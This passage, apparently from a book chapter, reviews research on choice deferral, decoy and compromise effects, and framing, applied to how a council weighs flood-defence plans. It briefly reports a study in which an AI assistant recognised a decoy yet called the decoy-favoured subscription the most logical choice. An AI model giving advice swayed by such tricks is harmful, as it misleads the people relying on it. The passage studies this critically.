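| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

More students waited when there were two good players than when there was one. This breaks a condition called *regularity*, which follows from the assumption that people choose whatever they value most. Write $P(x, M)$ for the probability that someone chooses $x$ from the set $M$. If a larger set $N$ contains everything in $M$, regularity requires

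$$P(x, N) \le P(x, M) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } M.$$

Waiting is one of the options. A student who would buy the Sony player if it were the only one on sale can still buy it when the Aiwa is also on sale, so adding the Aiwa gives her no reason to wait instead.

One objection is that seeing a second player at a bargain price in the same shop might suggest that bargains are common, which would make waiting sensible. Tversky and Shafir therefore ran other experiments that avoid this problem. In one, people first looked through all 12 available gambles or apartments. They were then shown two and could pick one or ask for another from the list, at some cost or risk. When one of the two dominated the other, 40% asked for another option. When each was better on one attribute, 64% did, even though the dominant option from the first condition was still available.

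In another experiment, 80 students who had earned $1.50 could exchange it for a prize worth a little over $2. When the only prize was a metal pen, 75% made the exchange. When they could choose between the metal pen and a pair of plastic pens, only 47% took either.

These were small studies. With about 120 students in each group, the rise in waiting from 34% to 46% has borderline statistical significance.

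### What makes a choice hard

Ravi Dhar (1997) found that people deferred choices more often when the options were almost equally attractive, but that this effect became much weaker after they had practised making monetary tradeoffs among the options. This suggests that some people wait because they haven't yet worked out their preferences, in which case an exercise such as even swaps could help. But when the options are close, choosing the worse one also does little harm. At equal weights, B scores 0.68 and A scores 0.67, so a council that delays the work to find out which is better will probably lose more by waiting than by picking the wrong one.

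Other choices are hard because of what the person has to give up. Mary Frances Luce's 1998 research suggested that people may be more likely to postpone a decision when the tradeoffs are emotionally difficult. Choosing B over C saves money but leaves 200 more homes exposed, and a member who knows some of the residents may find this painful. Urminsky and Kivetz argue that people often settle such conflicts with a justification from outside the tradeoff, and that having some justification may matter more than how strong it is. So if a presenter mentions that a grant application closes on Friday, the grant may influence the vote more than it should.

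People also refuse to consider some tradeoffs. Philip Tetlock calls these *taboo tradeoffs*, and the standard example is putting a price on a human life. People may think badly of an official merely for considering one. A table showing the cost per home protected is unlikely to offend anybody, but one showing the cost per life saved might, even though the council implicitly sets such a price whenever it turns down a safer plan.

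The importance of a decision can itself lead people to postpone it. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) found in seven experiments that people deferred important decisions more than unimportant ones, whatever the options, unless one option was clearly dominant. They did so even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. So a council might postpone a vote on flood defences partly because the decision is important, even if nobody expects to learn anything in the meantime.

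### The attempt to repeat the results

The idea that conflict makes people defer has not held up well. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) reexamines the published data and reports 40 replications with 26,703 participants. The replications compared deferral when people had one option or two, when the options involved a tradeoff or one dominated the other, and when tradeoffs were difficult or easy. The paper concludes that the results cast doubt on the earlier research and that nobody has yet shown a robust link between conflict and deferral. Itamar Simonson also co-wrote the 1993 paper on reasons.

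*New Insights into the Dynamics of Deferred Decisions* (Evangelidis, 2020), an abstract written when the project had 35 replications, reports the reverse of the original pattern. People who saw two options that involved a tradeoff mostly deferred less than people who saw only one of them.

This is easy to explain, since a second option gives people another chance to find something they want. The harder question is how conflict could ever outweigh that benefit. Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict and Deferral in A Class of Logit Models*, treats the value of not choosing as something that can change with the difficulty of the set. A simple model of this kind is

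$$P(\text{defer}, M) = \frac{D(M)}{D(M) + \sum_{x \in M} u(x)},$$

where $u(x)$ is the attractiveness of option $x$ and $D(M)$ is the attractiveness of not choosing from the set $M$. For the Sony alone, the students' answers fit $u = 66$ and $D = 34$. If $D$ stayed at 34, adding an equally attractive Aiwa would lower deferral to 34/166, or about 20%. To produce the 46% that Tversky and Shafir found, $D$ would have to rise to about 112, more than three times its original value. Conflict would therefore have to be a strong deterrent to produce their result, and the replications suggest that it usually isn't.

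### Physicians with one drug or two

Professionals might be less susceptible than students, because they make similar decisions every week. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) tested this in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* by mailing 287 family physicians in Ontario the case of a patient with osteoarthritis of the hip. When only one medication was available, 72% of the physicians prescribed it. When two were available, only 53% prescribed either.

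Similar effects appeared among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons, who had to decide which patients should have artery surgery first, and among 41 members of the Ontario parliament. The legislators' task was the closest to a council vote. According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, legislators considering two hospitals for closure were more likely to close neither. But only 32% of the legislators surveyed replied, so this part of the evidence is weak.

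Later studies of physicians didn't replicate this result. Roswarski gave the osteoarthritis case to 190 physicians and found no difference between offering one drug and two (*Human decision-making in medicine*). In a 2025 trial with 402 US primary care physicians, Altinger, Maher and colleagues found the opposite effect (*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*). Physicians chose an alternative to the existing treatment plan in 44% of decisions when they had one alternative, and in 62% when they had two or more.

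Each physician in this trial considered two cases. In one, an updated version of the hip case, the existing plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the alternative was to also start an anti-inflammatory drug. The share of physicians choosing a drug rose from 57.5% when one was offered to 67.8% when two were. In the other case, a patient with back pain wanted more of an opioid painkiller. An on-screen alert recommended considering an anti-inflammatory drug instead and listed one to four of them.

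The trial differed from the 1995 survey in several ways. The drugs had similar risks and benefits, and the descriptions specified the dose and how often to take it. The researchers picked the drugs at random from a longer list so that physicians' preferences for particular drugs wouldn't determine the result. They also told the physicians to assume there was no single right answer and no difference in cost. These differences may have made the choice between drugs easier than in 1995, and a physician who sees no important difference between two drugs has little reason to feel torn.

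We would also expect some increase from arithmetic. A physician who picks at random between the existing plan and one drug will pick the drug half the time. With two drugs, she will pick one of them two-thirds of the time. The table compares the back-pain results with random choice and with the share rule above. For the share rule, we assume that the opioid's attractiveness stays fixed and that each extra drug is as attractive as the first.

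| Anti-inflammatory drugs listed | Physicians who chose one | Everyone chooses at random | Share rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 50% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 67% | 47% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 55.2% | 80% | 64% |

Random choice can't explain the whole increase in this case. Because only 30.5% chose the single drug, at most 61% of the physicians could have been choosing at random. If 61% were, and the rest always prescribed the opioid, a second drug would have raised the share to only about 41%. In the hip case, however, the ten-point increase is about what we would expect if six in ten physicians chose at random. Altinger and colleagues consider random choice unlikely. They removed people who answered too quickly or failed attention checks, and they found no further increase beyond two drugs. But each group with two, three or four drugs had fewer than 70 physicians, so the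 true share with four drugs could easily be ten points higher or lower than 55%, and the trial can't show whether the share levelled off after two drugs or kept rising slowly.

Deliberate choice can produce a similar increase. A physician who distrusts one anti-inflammatory drug may accept another, so a longer list is more likely to include one she would prescribe. She may also take a list of several similar drugs as a recommendation.

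Another reason for caution is that the groups differed more than is usual with random assignment. Women were 58% of the physicians who saw one drug but 41% of those who saw more than one, and the main analysis did not adjust for this.

Even so, the trial and the larger set of replications agree, and together they outweigh the 1995 survey. A presenter who hides C, hoping to get the council to approve something, is relying on an effect that may well be the opposite. The physician data also suggest a way to manipulate the vote. If the council can approve a floodwall or leave the river alone, listing four nearly identical walls could increase the total vote for walls without giving anyone a better reason to build one.

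### Choosing one plan or rejecting the other

The wording of a question may also affect which reasons people look for. If the council has narrowed its list to two plans, the chair can ask which to approve or which to drop. These questions should have the same result, but *Choosing versus rejecting* (Shafir, 1993) reported that they often don't.

In Shafir's best-known problem, 170 people imagined that they were deciding who should have custody of a child. One parent was average in most respects. The other had a good income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems and a lot of work travel. When asked who should get custody, 64% named the second parent. When asked who should be denied custody, 55% also named the second parent. If the questions were equivalent, these figures would add up to 100%, not 119%. Shafir argues that people pay more attention to strengths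 when choosing and to weaknesses when rejecting. Plan D resembles the second parent, because it protects the most homes but costs the most and takes the longest. In a vote between D and B, many people might name D whether they were asked which plan to approve or which to drop.

In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems produced effects similar to Shafir's, two produced opposite effects and four produced none. In the custody problem, the share of people who awarded custody to the second parent and the share who denied it added up to 102%.

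The problems with clear effects had a different pattern. In one, 85% of people chose a particular lottery, but only 67% kept it when asked which to give up. In another, 9% voted for a particular candidate, but 29% kept him when asked whom to vote against. Chandrashekar and colleagues favour the explanation that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between the options when choosing. A simpler explanation is that some people misread the question about rejecting. Both results would follow if about a quarter of participants named the option they wanted to keep.

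Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, object that people now read the old descriptions differently. For example, "average working hours" used to seem neutral in a parent but now seems good. They wrote a new custody problem with descriptions that people currently rate as clearly good, clearly bad or neutral. This time, 71% awarded custody to the parent with both clearly good and clearly bad points, and 57% denied it to the same parent. Misreading can't explain this result, because careless answers would pull the share denying custody towards 50%, not past it. The effect seems real under the right conditions, but Shafir and Cheek had to select the descriptions carefully to produce it. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, stand by their conclusion that only two of the eight original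 problems replicated.

A presenter can easily guard against the effect by asking both which plan to approve and which to drop. If the council would approve D over B but also drop D before B, it hasn't really decided between them. Donald Redelmeier suggested that physicians make a similar check by naming the second-best option after choosing and confirming that their choice is better.

### When waiting is a mistake

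Whether the council should wait depends on what waiting could bring and what it would cost. Suppose the present plans will still be available later. Let $V$ be the value of the best plan now, $p$ the chance that waiting produces a better one, $V'$ the value of that better plan, and $c$ the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$p\,(V' - V) > c.$$

For the member who gives homes a weight of 0.6, the best plan is C, at 0.68. The engineers think there is a one-in-four chance that another year's work would produce a plan worth 0.80 to her. She gives time a weight of 0.2, so a year's delay would lower a plan's value to her by 0.04. The expected gain from waiting is 0.25 × 0.12, or 0.03, which is less than the loss from delay, so she should approve C now. If the list had only A and F on it, her best plan would be worth 0.40 and the expected gain would be 0.10, so she should wait. The reason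 to wait would be that both plans are poor, not that they are almost tied for her.

People seem to respond to this at least partly. *Decide To Defer* (Su, 2023) reports a small experiment in which people deferred more when the options were similar and when the options were poor. A low average value across the options was the strongest predictor of deferral.

Waiting for information is a mistake if the information can't change the decision. Shafir and colleagues describe an experiment in which students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. About the same share would buy it whether they knew they had passed (54%) or failed (57%). But only 32% of those who didn't yet know would buy it, and 61% would pay $5 to postpone the decision until the result came out. A council makes the same mistake if it waits for a new rainfall survey when it would approve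 C whatever the survey found.

People sometimes postpone a decision without meaning to. Sudeep Bhatia explains several findings about deferral with a model in which people fail to choose before a certain time (described in Medical Xpress, 2016). A council that runs out of time in this way may need a longer meeting more than better plans.

Forcing a quick decision is a poor way to prevent postponement. Dhar and Nowlis, in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, found that time pressure reduced deferral in high-conflict choices, apparently because people relied more on rules that ignore tradeoffs. Time pressure would make the council more likely to approve a plan, but not necessarily the one its members would prefer after weighing the figures.

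### Offering "none of these"

A person who can't reject the whole list may approve a poor plan just to finish. The presenter should therefore include "none of these" as an option and describe what it involves. In the flood table, this option could have its own row showing how many homes would stay unprotected and the expected flood damage for each year of delay, so that the decision-maker can see the harm from waiting.

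These experiments don't compare different ways of offering such an option, so the best design is a matter of judgement. But since people decline to choose for different reasons, a single "none of these" button would give the presenter little to work with. It would be more useful to ask which of these applies:

- *None of the plans is good enough.* The member says what is wrong with them, and the presenter looks for plans that fix it.
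- *Several are acceptable, but I can't decide.* The presenter goes through the tradeoff between the best two. If they are still nearly tied, the council can pick either.
- *I need to know something first.* The member says what she needs to know and how the answer could change her vote.
- *We shouldn't do anything now.* The council keeps the existing arrangement and sets a date for looking at it again.

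A space for comments would help with the first answer. In Longyearbyen, it would have let residents ask for the nuclear plant that the sliders left out. This answer is also more reasonable when an AI system can draw up new plans in an afternoon, because the council loses less time by asking for another list. But the new plans have to address the complaint. More walls won't help a member who rejected every wall because it would cut the town off from the river.

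## How the other plans on the list change the choice

Adding a plan to a list can also change which of the existing plans people prefer. Suppose a council is split between B and C when the engineers add a third plan. Many theories of choice assume regularity, the condition that the CD-player experiment seemed to break: a new plan can't make people more likely to choose an old one. Some also assume a stricter rule, that a new plan leaves the relative shares of the old ones unchanged. If the set $N$ contains everything in $M$ and more, then

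$$\frac{P(B, N)}{P(C, N)} = \frac{P(B, M)}{P(C, M)}.$$

R. Duncan Luce built this rule into a model of choice in 1959. People break it in at least three ways.

The *similarity effect* is the least puzzling. Twelve council members are split evenly between B and C when the engineers add the second version of C, which has a wider channel instead of a wall and identical figures. The six who prefer C now split evenly between its two versions, so B wins with six votes to three and three, although nobody has changed her mind about what matters. This breaks the rule about relative shares but not regularity. A presenter who wants B to win can exploit the effect by listing near-copies of C and holding a single vote. A second round between the two leading plans would restore the tie.

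### A weak plan beside a strong one

In the *attraction effect*, adding a plan makes people more likely to choose the plan it resembles. The new plan is usually a *decoy*, a plan that is dominated by one rival but not by the others. E is a natural decoy for C because C beats it on everything, while B doesn't dominate it because E protects 150 more homes than B. If the council sees B, C and E, some members may switch from B to C, even though nobody has a reason to want E.

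Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) tested this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They had 153 business students choose cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets from tables that gave two numbers for each product. In one problem, one beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40. On average, adding a decoy raised the share of the product that dominated it by about nine percentage points, equivalent to one vote on a council of eleven. Students chose the decoys themselves only about 2% of the time.

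Decoys that were worse than the favoured product only on its weak attribute added 13 points, those worse only on its strong attribute added four, and those worse on both added eight. E is most like the last group, since C beats it on cost and time, where C is weaker than B, and on homes, where C is stronger than B.

Tversky's elimination by aspects can explain the similarity effect, because near-copies tend to pass and fail the same cutoffs, but it can't explain the attraction effect. The model obeys regularity, which means that adding a plan to the list never makes an existing plan more likely to be chosen.

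### The plan in the middle

A presenter who favours C can also help it by adding D, which is a respectable plan. C is slower and more expensive than B, but with D on the list, C is in the middle on all three attributes. Adding A instead puts B in the middle.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that people tend to favour the middle option, a tendency he called the *compromise effect*. He had 372 students choose products such as calculators, apartments and mouthwash. A product's share was 17.5 points higher on average when it was in the middle than when it wasn't. A $299 television, for example, had a 48% share when it was in the middle and 23% otherwise.

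The compromise effect breaks the rule about relative shares because C's share rises relative to B's when D is added. It doesn't have to break regularity, because D also takes some of C's supporters, so C's total share may fall.

Some of Simonson's sets showed the extreme option but marked it as unavailable, and the effect still appeared. The share of one calculator battery rose from 40% to 66% when an unavailable battery put it in the middle. This is a problem for a presenter that conscientiously describes the plans it left out, because a note saying that D was too expensive may make C look moderate.

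The methods for picking a few plans from many also affect which plan is in the middle, even when nobody intends it. The regret rule shows A, C and D, so C is in the middle, while directed coverage shows A, B and C, so B is.

### Reasons, ranges and attention

Simonson thinks this happens because people look for a choice they can justify. C is better than E on everything, whatever the listener thinks a home is worth, so that comparison makes a convenient tie-breaker. To test this, he promised half the students confidentiality and told the others that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications. On average, a product's share was about 24 points higher when it dominated the decoy than when its rival did if choices were confidential, and 41 points higher if they weren't. This is worrying because council members vote in public. The need to justify a choice made no clear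 difference to the compromise effect in the same study, though it had in a smaller pilot.

Another explanation is that people judge each difference against the range of values they see. For example, a member might give homes a weight of 0.45 and the other two attributes 0.275 each, and rescale each attribute to its range across the plans she can see.

| Plans shown | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|
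| B and C | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B, C and E | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| B, C and D | 0.55 | 0.62 |

When the list has only B and C, C has the worse cost and schedule. Adding E, which is worse than C on both, makes C's weaknesses seem smaller, and C overtakes B. D has much the same effect, so the same mechanism can produce both the attraction and compromise effects. But it can't fully explain them. Huber and colleagues found that decoys that stretched the range further worked no better than moderate ones, and Simonson still found both effects after printing the full market range beside each attribute.

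A decoy may also work by drawing attention to the attribute on which the plan that dominates it is strong. However, *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows mathematically that attraction can arise even if people consider the same attributes throughout, because a decoy changes how the other options rank. For example, adding E pushes B from second place to third on homes but leaves C second on cost.

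People may also treat the list as information, which would be less irrational. If E is on it, somebody presumably thinks plans of that kind are worth considering. Huber and colleagues suggested that people might take a decoy to be popular, and Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found support for this with beer, cars and television sets. A council could reasonably learn something from a list its engineers drew up in good faith, but the same inference would mislead it if the presenter had added E to help C.

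### Numbers, pictures and failed replications

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reported 38 studies that challenged the long-held view that the attraction effect is one of the most dependable findings about choice. The effect appeared in four of five tests that described the options only with numbers, in two of five that added pictures or words to the numbers, and in none of the 27 in which people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute or read a description of it.

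The most informative tests presented the same options in two formats. They showed the chance of winning a gamble as either a number or a shaded wheel, and the picture quality of a television as either a rating or a photograph.

| Choice | Format | Target's share without the decoy | Target's share with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first experiment | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
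| Gambles, second experiment | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Numbers | 33% | 57% |
| | Photographs | 53% | 35% |

In both gamble experiments, the target's share of choices was almost the same in the two formats when the decoy was present. The formats differed mainly when it was absent, so the wheels alone may have made the target more attractive, leaving the decoy little room to increase its share. This can't explain the television result, where the decoy seemed to hurt the target. A much larger repeat did not reproduce that reversal, but again found an attraction effect with numbers and no effect with pictures.

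In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect across 23 kinds of product and got 11 reliable results. Meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures both made the effect substantially smaller. But it can still occur with text. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Eickhoff in which people judging search results rated an irrelevant document as more relevant when a clearly worse one was beside it.

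The best-known demonstration has also failed to replicate. In it, people choose between a cheap web subscription to a magazine and a combined print and web subscription for $125. The decoy is a print-only subscription, also for $125. In an MBA class of only 59 students, adding the decoy raised the combined subscription's share from 43% to 72%. Frederick and colleagues repeated the test with hundreds of picnickers and about 2,000 web users and found no increase either time.

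The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) adapted the same problem for an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. It found no decoy effect among people who chose without help, but did find one among people who saw advice from an AI assistant before answering. User testing suggested why. Without the decoy, the assistant sometimes warned that the expensive subscription was there to distort people's sense of price. When the decoy was included, the assistant correctly identified the trick but then called the combined subscription the most logical choice. An assistant may therefore recognise a decoy and still give advice that depends on it. The comparison between groups is imperfect, because 94% of those without AI finished the survey but only 70% of those shown the advice did.

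Defenders of the attraction effect reply that a decoy has little influence on people who already have a clear favourite. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) note that the research has covered only people who are nearly indifferent between the main options. This defence is fair, but it also implies that the harm is limited, since a nearly indifferent member loses little by switching from B to C. The harm is greater if enough of these members switch to decide the vote.

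The flood table contains only numbers, and many council members may lack settled preferences, so the council's situation is closer to the successful experiments than to the failed ones. But the table has three attributes instead of two, and Huber and colleagues expected dominance to matter less in complicated tables because people would find it harder to notice.

### Decoys in charts

A scatterplot is a picture, but it still lets people compare exact values. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2017) tested whether decoys work in scatterplots. With three options, the experiment partly replicated the effect in a table and found similar results in a scatterplot. In a second experiment, each plot showed about 20 options, and the additional dominated points still shifted people's choices. Another scatterplot experiment, reported on the researchers'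 page of experimental materials, was inconclusive.

This matters for planning software, which may plot every design it has tried. If the search happened to produce a dozen poor variations on C and none on B, those variations could make C look better to the council simply because of how the software searched.

### Surrounding a favourite with unacceptable plans

Officials complained about option lists designed to steer a choice long before computers displayed plans. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Henry Kissinger describes bureaucrats' habit of offering a president several options of which only the middle one is real. His joking example was a choice between nuclear war, the present policy and surrender. The memoir is evidence that the complaint existed, but it doesn't establish how common the practice was, and Kissinger was competing for influence with the departments he mocked.

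His example can also be explained without the compromise effect. Nobody would choose nuclear war or surrender, so the president has only one real option, though the list shows three. In the experiments above, at least two options are acceptable, and a third affects the choice between them. A council in the president's position needs more good plans, so removing the bad ones won't help. It could ask the presenter to say, for each plan on the list, what sort of council ought to prefer it. Plan D suits a council that puts homes far above money and time, but the presenter probably couldn't give a good answer for "Evacuate the district".

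### What the remedies remove

The simplest remedy for attraction is to delete dominated plans before anyone sees the list. That removes E, the only plan that goes round the cemetery. It doesn't remove F, which B nearly dominates. Simonson reports that Joel Huber and Christopher Puto found attraction with such options too, so F could still draw members to B. Deleting dominated plans also doesn't prevent the compromise effect. To stop D from making C the middle plan, the presenter would have to hide D, which is best for some members.

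*Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2019) tested two gentler approaches with scatterplots. Highlighting the undominated points weakened the bias but didn't eliminate it. Having people remove the dominated points themselves reduced it strongly. This second approach also lets council members see E, and object, before it is removed. The software should let members restore deleted plans, because a member may not think of the cemetery until later.

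There is only poor evidence that asking members what they value before they see any plans protects their choice from the influence of the other plans on the list. Simonson's students rated the importance of the attributes first and still showed a strong attraction effect, although he had no group that skipped the ratings, so the ratings might have helped a little. In one of Frederick and colleagues' television experiments, rating the pictures before choosing seemed to restore the effect, with the target's share rising from 34% to 41%. Early answers also leave out what people learn from seeing the plans.

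A presenter could also show members only B and C, ask them to choose, and then show the full list. If E changes a member's answer, that member can ask whether she learned anything from E that bears on the choice. The pair should come first because members who start with the full list may just repeat their answer when they see the pair. When Huber and colleagues had 93 of their students choose again two weeks later without the decoys, about 78% of the choices were the same as before. The students may have had firm preferences, but Huber and colleagues suspected that many were simply repeating their earlier answers.

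## How the wording and units of outcomes change the choice

A presenter can also change a vote by rewording the outcomes, without changing the list of plans. Suppose the river district has 1,000 homes. The presenter can say that Plan B protects 700 homes or that it leaves 300 exposed, and a council member who likes the first description may dislike the second. Psychologists use the term *framing effect* for a change in people's choices caused by describing the same outcome differently.

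### The disease problem

In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

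| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% of 152 students |
| Deaths | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% of 155 students |

If we take the numbers as exact, the two rows describe the same programmes. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. "Saved" suggests comparing the result with everybody dying, and "die" suggests comparing it with everybody living. Each additional gain or loss also matters less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives a later version of the formula for the value of an outcome $x$:

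$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses.} \end{cases}$$

Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 106, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 93, so the certain programme has the higher value. But 400 certain deaths are worth −439, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −418, so the gamble has the higher value. These calculations use the stated probabilities, although the full theory adjusts them too. The reversal comes from the exponent of 0.88, which flattens the curve as the numbers grow. The factor of 2.25 makes losses matter more than gains, but has no effect here because it multiplies both options in the second comparison.

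### How large the effects are

The disease problem is an example of *risky-choice framing*, in which wording shifts people's choices between a safe option and a gamble. Kühberger puts the effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. He cites a meta-analysis of similar problems in which 63% of people chose the certain gain and 41% the certain loss. That 22-point gap is less than half the 50-point gap in the original problem, but still large enough to change many votes. The effect also appeared in every sample in *Online panels in social science research*, and was no smaller among people who had seen the problem before.

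*Attribute framing* describes one quality of an option positively or negatively, such as calling beef 75% lean or 25% fat. It is more relevant to the flood table, which gives a single figure for each outcome and has no gambles. People usually rate the positively described option higher, but the effect on their behavior is less clear. Kühberger reviews a meta-analysis of food studies in which the wording changed attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations and intentions by only 0.05.

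*Goal framing* describes either the benefit of acting or the harm from not acting. A presenter could say that approving C instead of B will protect 200 more homes, or that rejecting C will leave 200 more homes exposed. Kühberger reports that meta-analyses of goal framing have found very small and mostly insignificant effects.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from the effects of wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in the disease problem among university faculty and physicians. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked physicians, patients and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but 10% of patients died during or soon after it. Overall, 18% of those shown survival rates chose radiation, compared with 44% of those shown death rates, and physicians were no less affected than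 patients.

### Are the two wordings equivalent?

David Mandel objects that the disease problem shows a mistake only if people read the numbers as exact. In everyday language, "200 will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved. Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the numbers this way can sensibly choose differently in the two versions.

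In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) describes an experiment in which he asked people how they had read the number in the certain option. 64% had read it as "at least" and 30% as "exactly", and the framing effect appeared only among people with the "at least" reading. This suggests that the "at least" reading may contribute to the effect, but people chose their own reading, and those who take numbers literally may also be more careful in other ways.

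Adding "exactly" to the numbers tests the objection more directly. In Mandel's own test, this reduced the gap between the two wordings from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction was not statistically significant. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *"Exactly"*, repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong effect. In their colleague's yearly class demonstration, which also uses "exactly", 63% chose the certain programme when it was described as saving 200 people and 25% when it was described as letting 400 die.

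Stating what happens to everyone also removes the ambiguity. The original wording does this for the gamble but not for the certain programme. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) had 1,697 US adults make four choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how many chose the gamble.

| Description | Gains | Losses | Gap |
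|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both options described completely | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

Describing both options completely therefore removed more than half of the effect. Earlier studies had usually found that complete descriptions removed all of it, but DeKay points out that most of those studies had fewer than 100 people reading the complete descriptions, compared with 477 in his. Mandel could reply that some ambiguity remains, since 24% of his participants still read the number as "at least" when the sentence covered everyone. But the "exactly" tests make it hard to attribute the whole effect to ambiguity.

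A different objection is that the choice of words conveys information. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it was full before, and listeners infer this. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether such hints can produce framing effects by themselves in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017). Students rated a basketball player 4.93 out of 10 when told he "made 40%" of his shots and 3.42 when told he "missed 60%". Other students read one of these descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates, so the player looked better by comparison.

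The researchers then gave each estimate to a new student, who read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. Students who received an estimate from someone who had read "made" rated the player at 5.50, compared with 4.46 for the others. All the new students read the same description of the player, so the difference came from the estimates alone.

If framing works by hinting at what is typical, it should have less effect on people who already know. In a second experiment, the wording changed ratings of a player by 2.27 points among people who knew least about basketball, but by only 0.56 among those who knew most. Basketball knowledge did not change the effect of wording on a similar question about a medical treatment. However, in an unplanned analysis, the difference by basketball knowledge appeared only among women; men showed no framing effect regardless of how much they knew.

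If an engineer says that plan B "leaves 300 homes exposed" because she thinks 300 is a lot, the wording may give the council a useful hint. The same phrase misleads the council if a program chose it arbitrarily. In either case, it is better to state the comparison openly, for example by saying that the six plans protect between 400 and 1,000 homes. An engineer who wants to recommend a plan should also do so openly.

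### Changing the units

Changing the units can have larger effects than changing a word. Here is the homes column of the flood table in three forms.

| Plan | Homes protected | Homes left exposed | Cost per home protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 600 | 50,000 |
| B | 700 | 300 | 50,000 |
| C | 900 | 100 | 56,000 |
| D | 1,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| E | 850 | 150 | 65,000 |
| F | 500 | 500 | 60,000 |

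A weighted sum gives the same result whether the outcome is stated as homes protected or homes exposed, because each plan keeps its place between the worst value and the best. People may still react differently to the two wordings. Protecting 29% more homes than B and leaving 67% fewer exposed describe the same advantage of plan C, but the second sounds like a much bigger improvement.

Counting exposed homes also helps D, the only plan with a count of zero. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people value eliminating a risk more than reducing it by the same amount. They cite an unpublished study of a vaccine that halved the chance of catching a disease. People found it less attractive when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains. A floodwall that offers "complete protection from river flooding"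 might appeal to people for the same reason, even if heavy rain can still flood the streets behind it.

Replacing the number of homes with cost per home changes the decision, because plan A then dominates every other plan. A is the cheapest and fastest and ties for the lowest cost per home, but it leaves 600 homes exposed. An average also doesn't show what the last few homes cost. D costs 80,000 per home overall, but the 100 homes it adds to C cost 300,000 each. A presenter who includes a ratio should therefore keep the totals beside it.

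The wording of a risk can be just as misleading. Suppose a wall lowers a home's chance of flooding from 2% a year to 1%. A presenter can truthfully say that the wall halves the risk or that it lowers it by one percentage point. Over 30 years, if each year's risk is independent, the wall lowers the chance of at least one flood from 45% to 26%. In a 2011 Cochrane review, Elie Akl and colleagues found that people rated relative reductions, such as "halves the risk", as more persuasive than absolute ones by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A council needs to see the risk before and after each plan, over the same period for every plan.

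Differences in the denominator cause similar mistakes. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that people rated a cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 in 100, even though the second rate is almost twice the first. People seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group.

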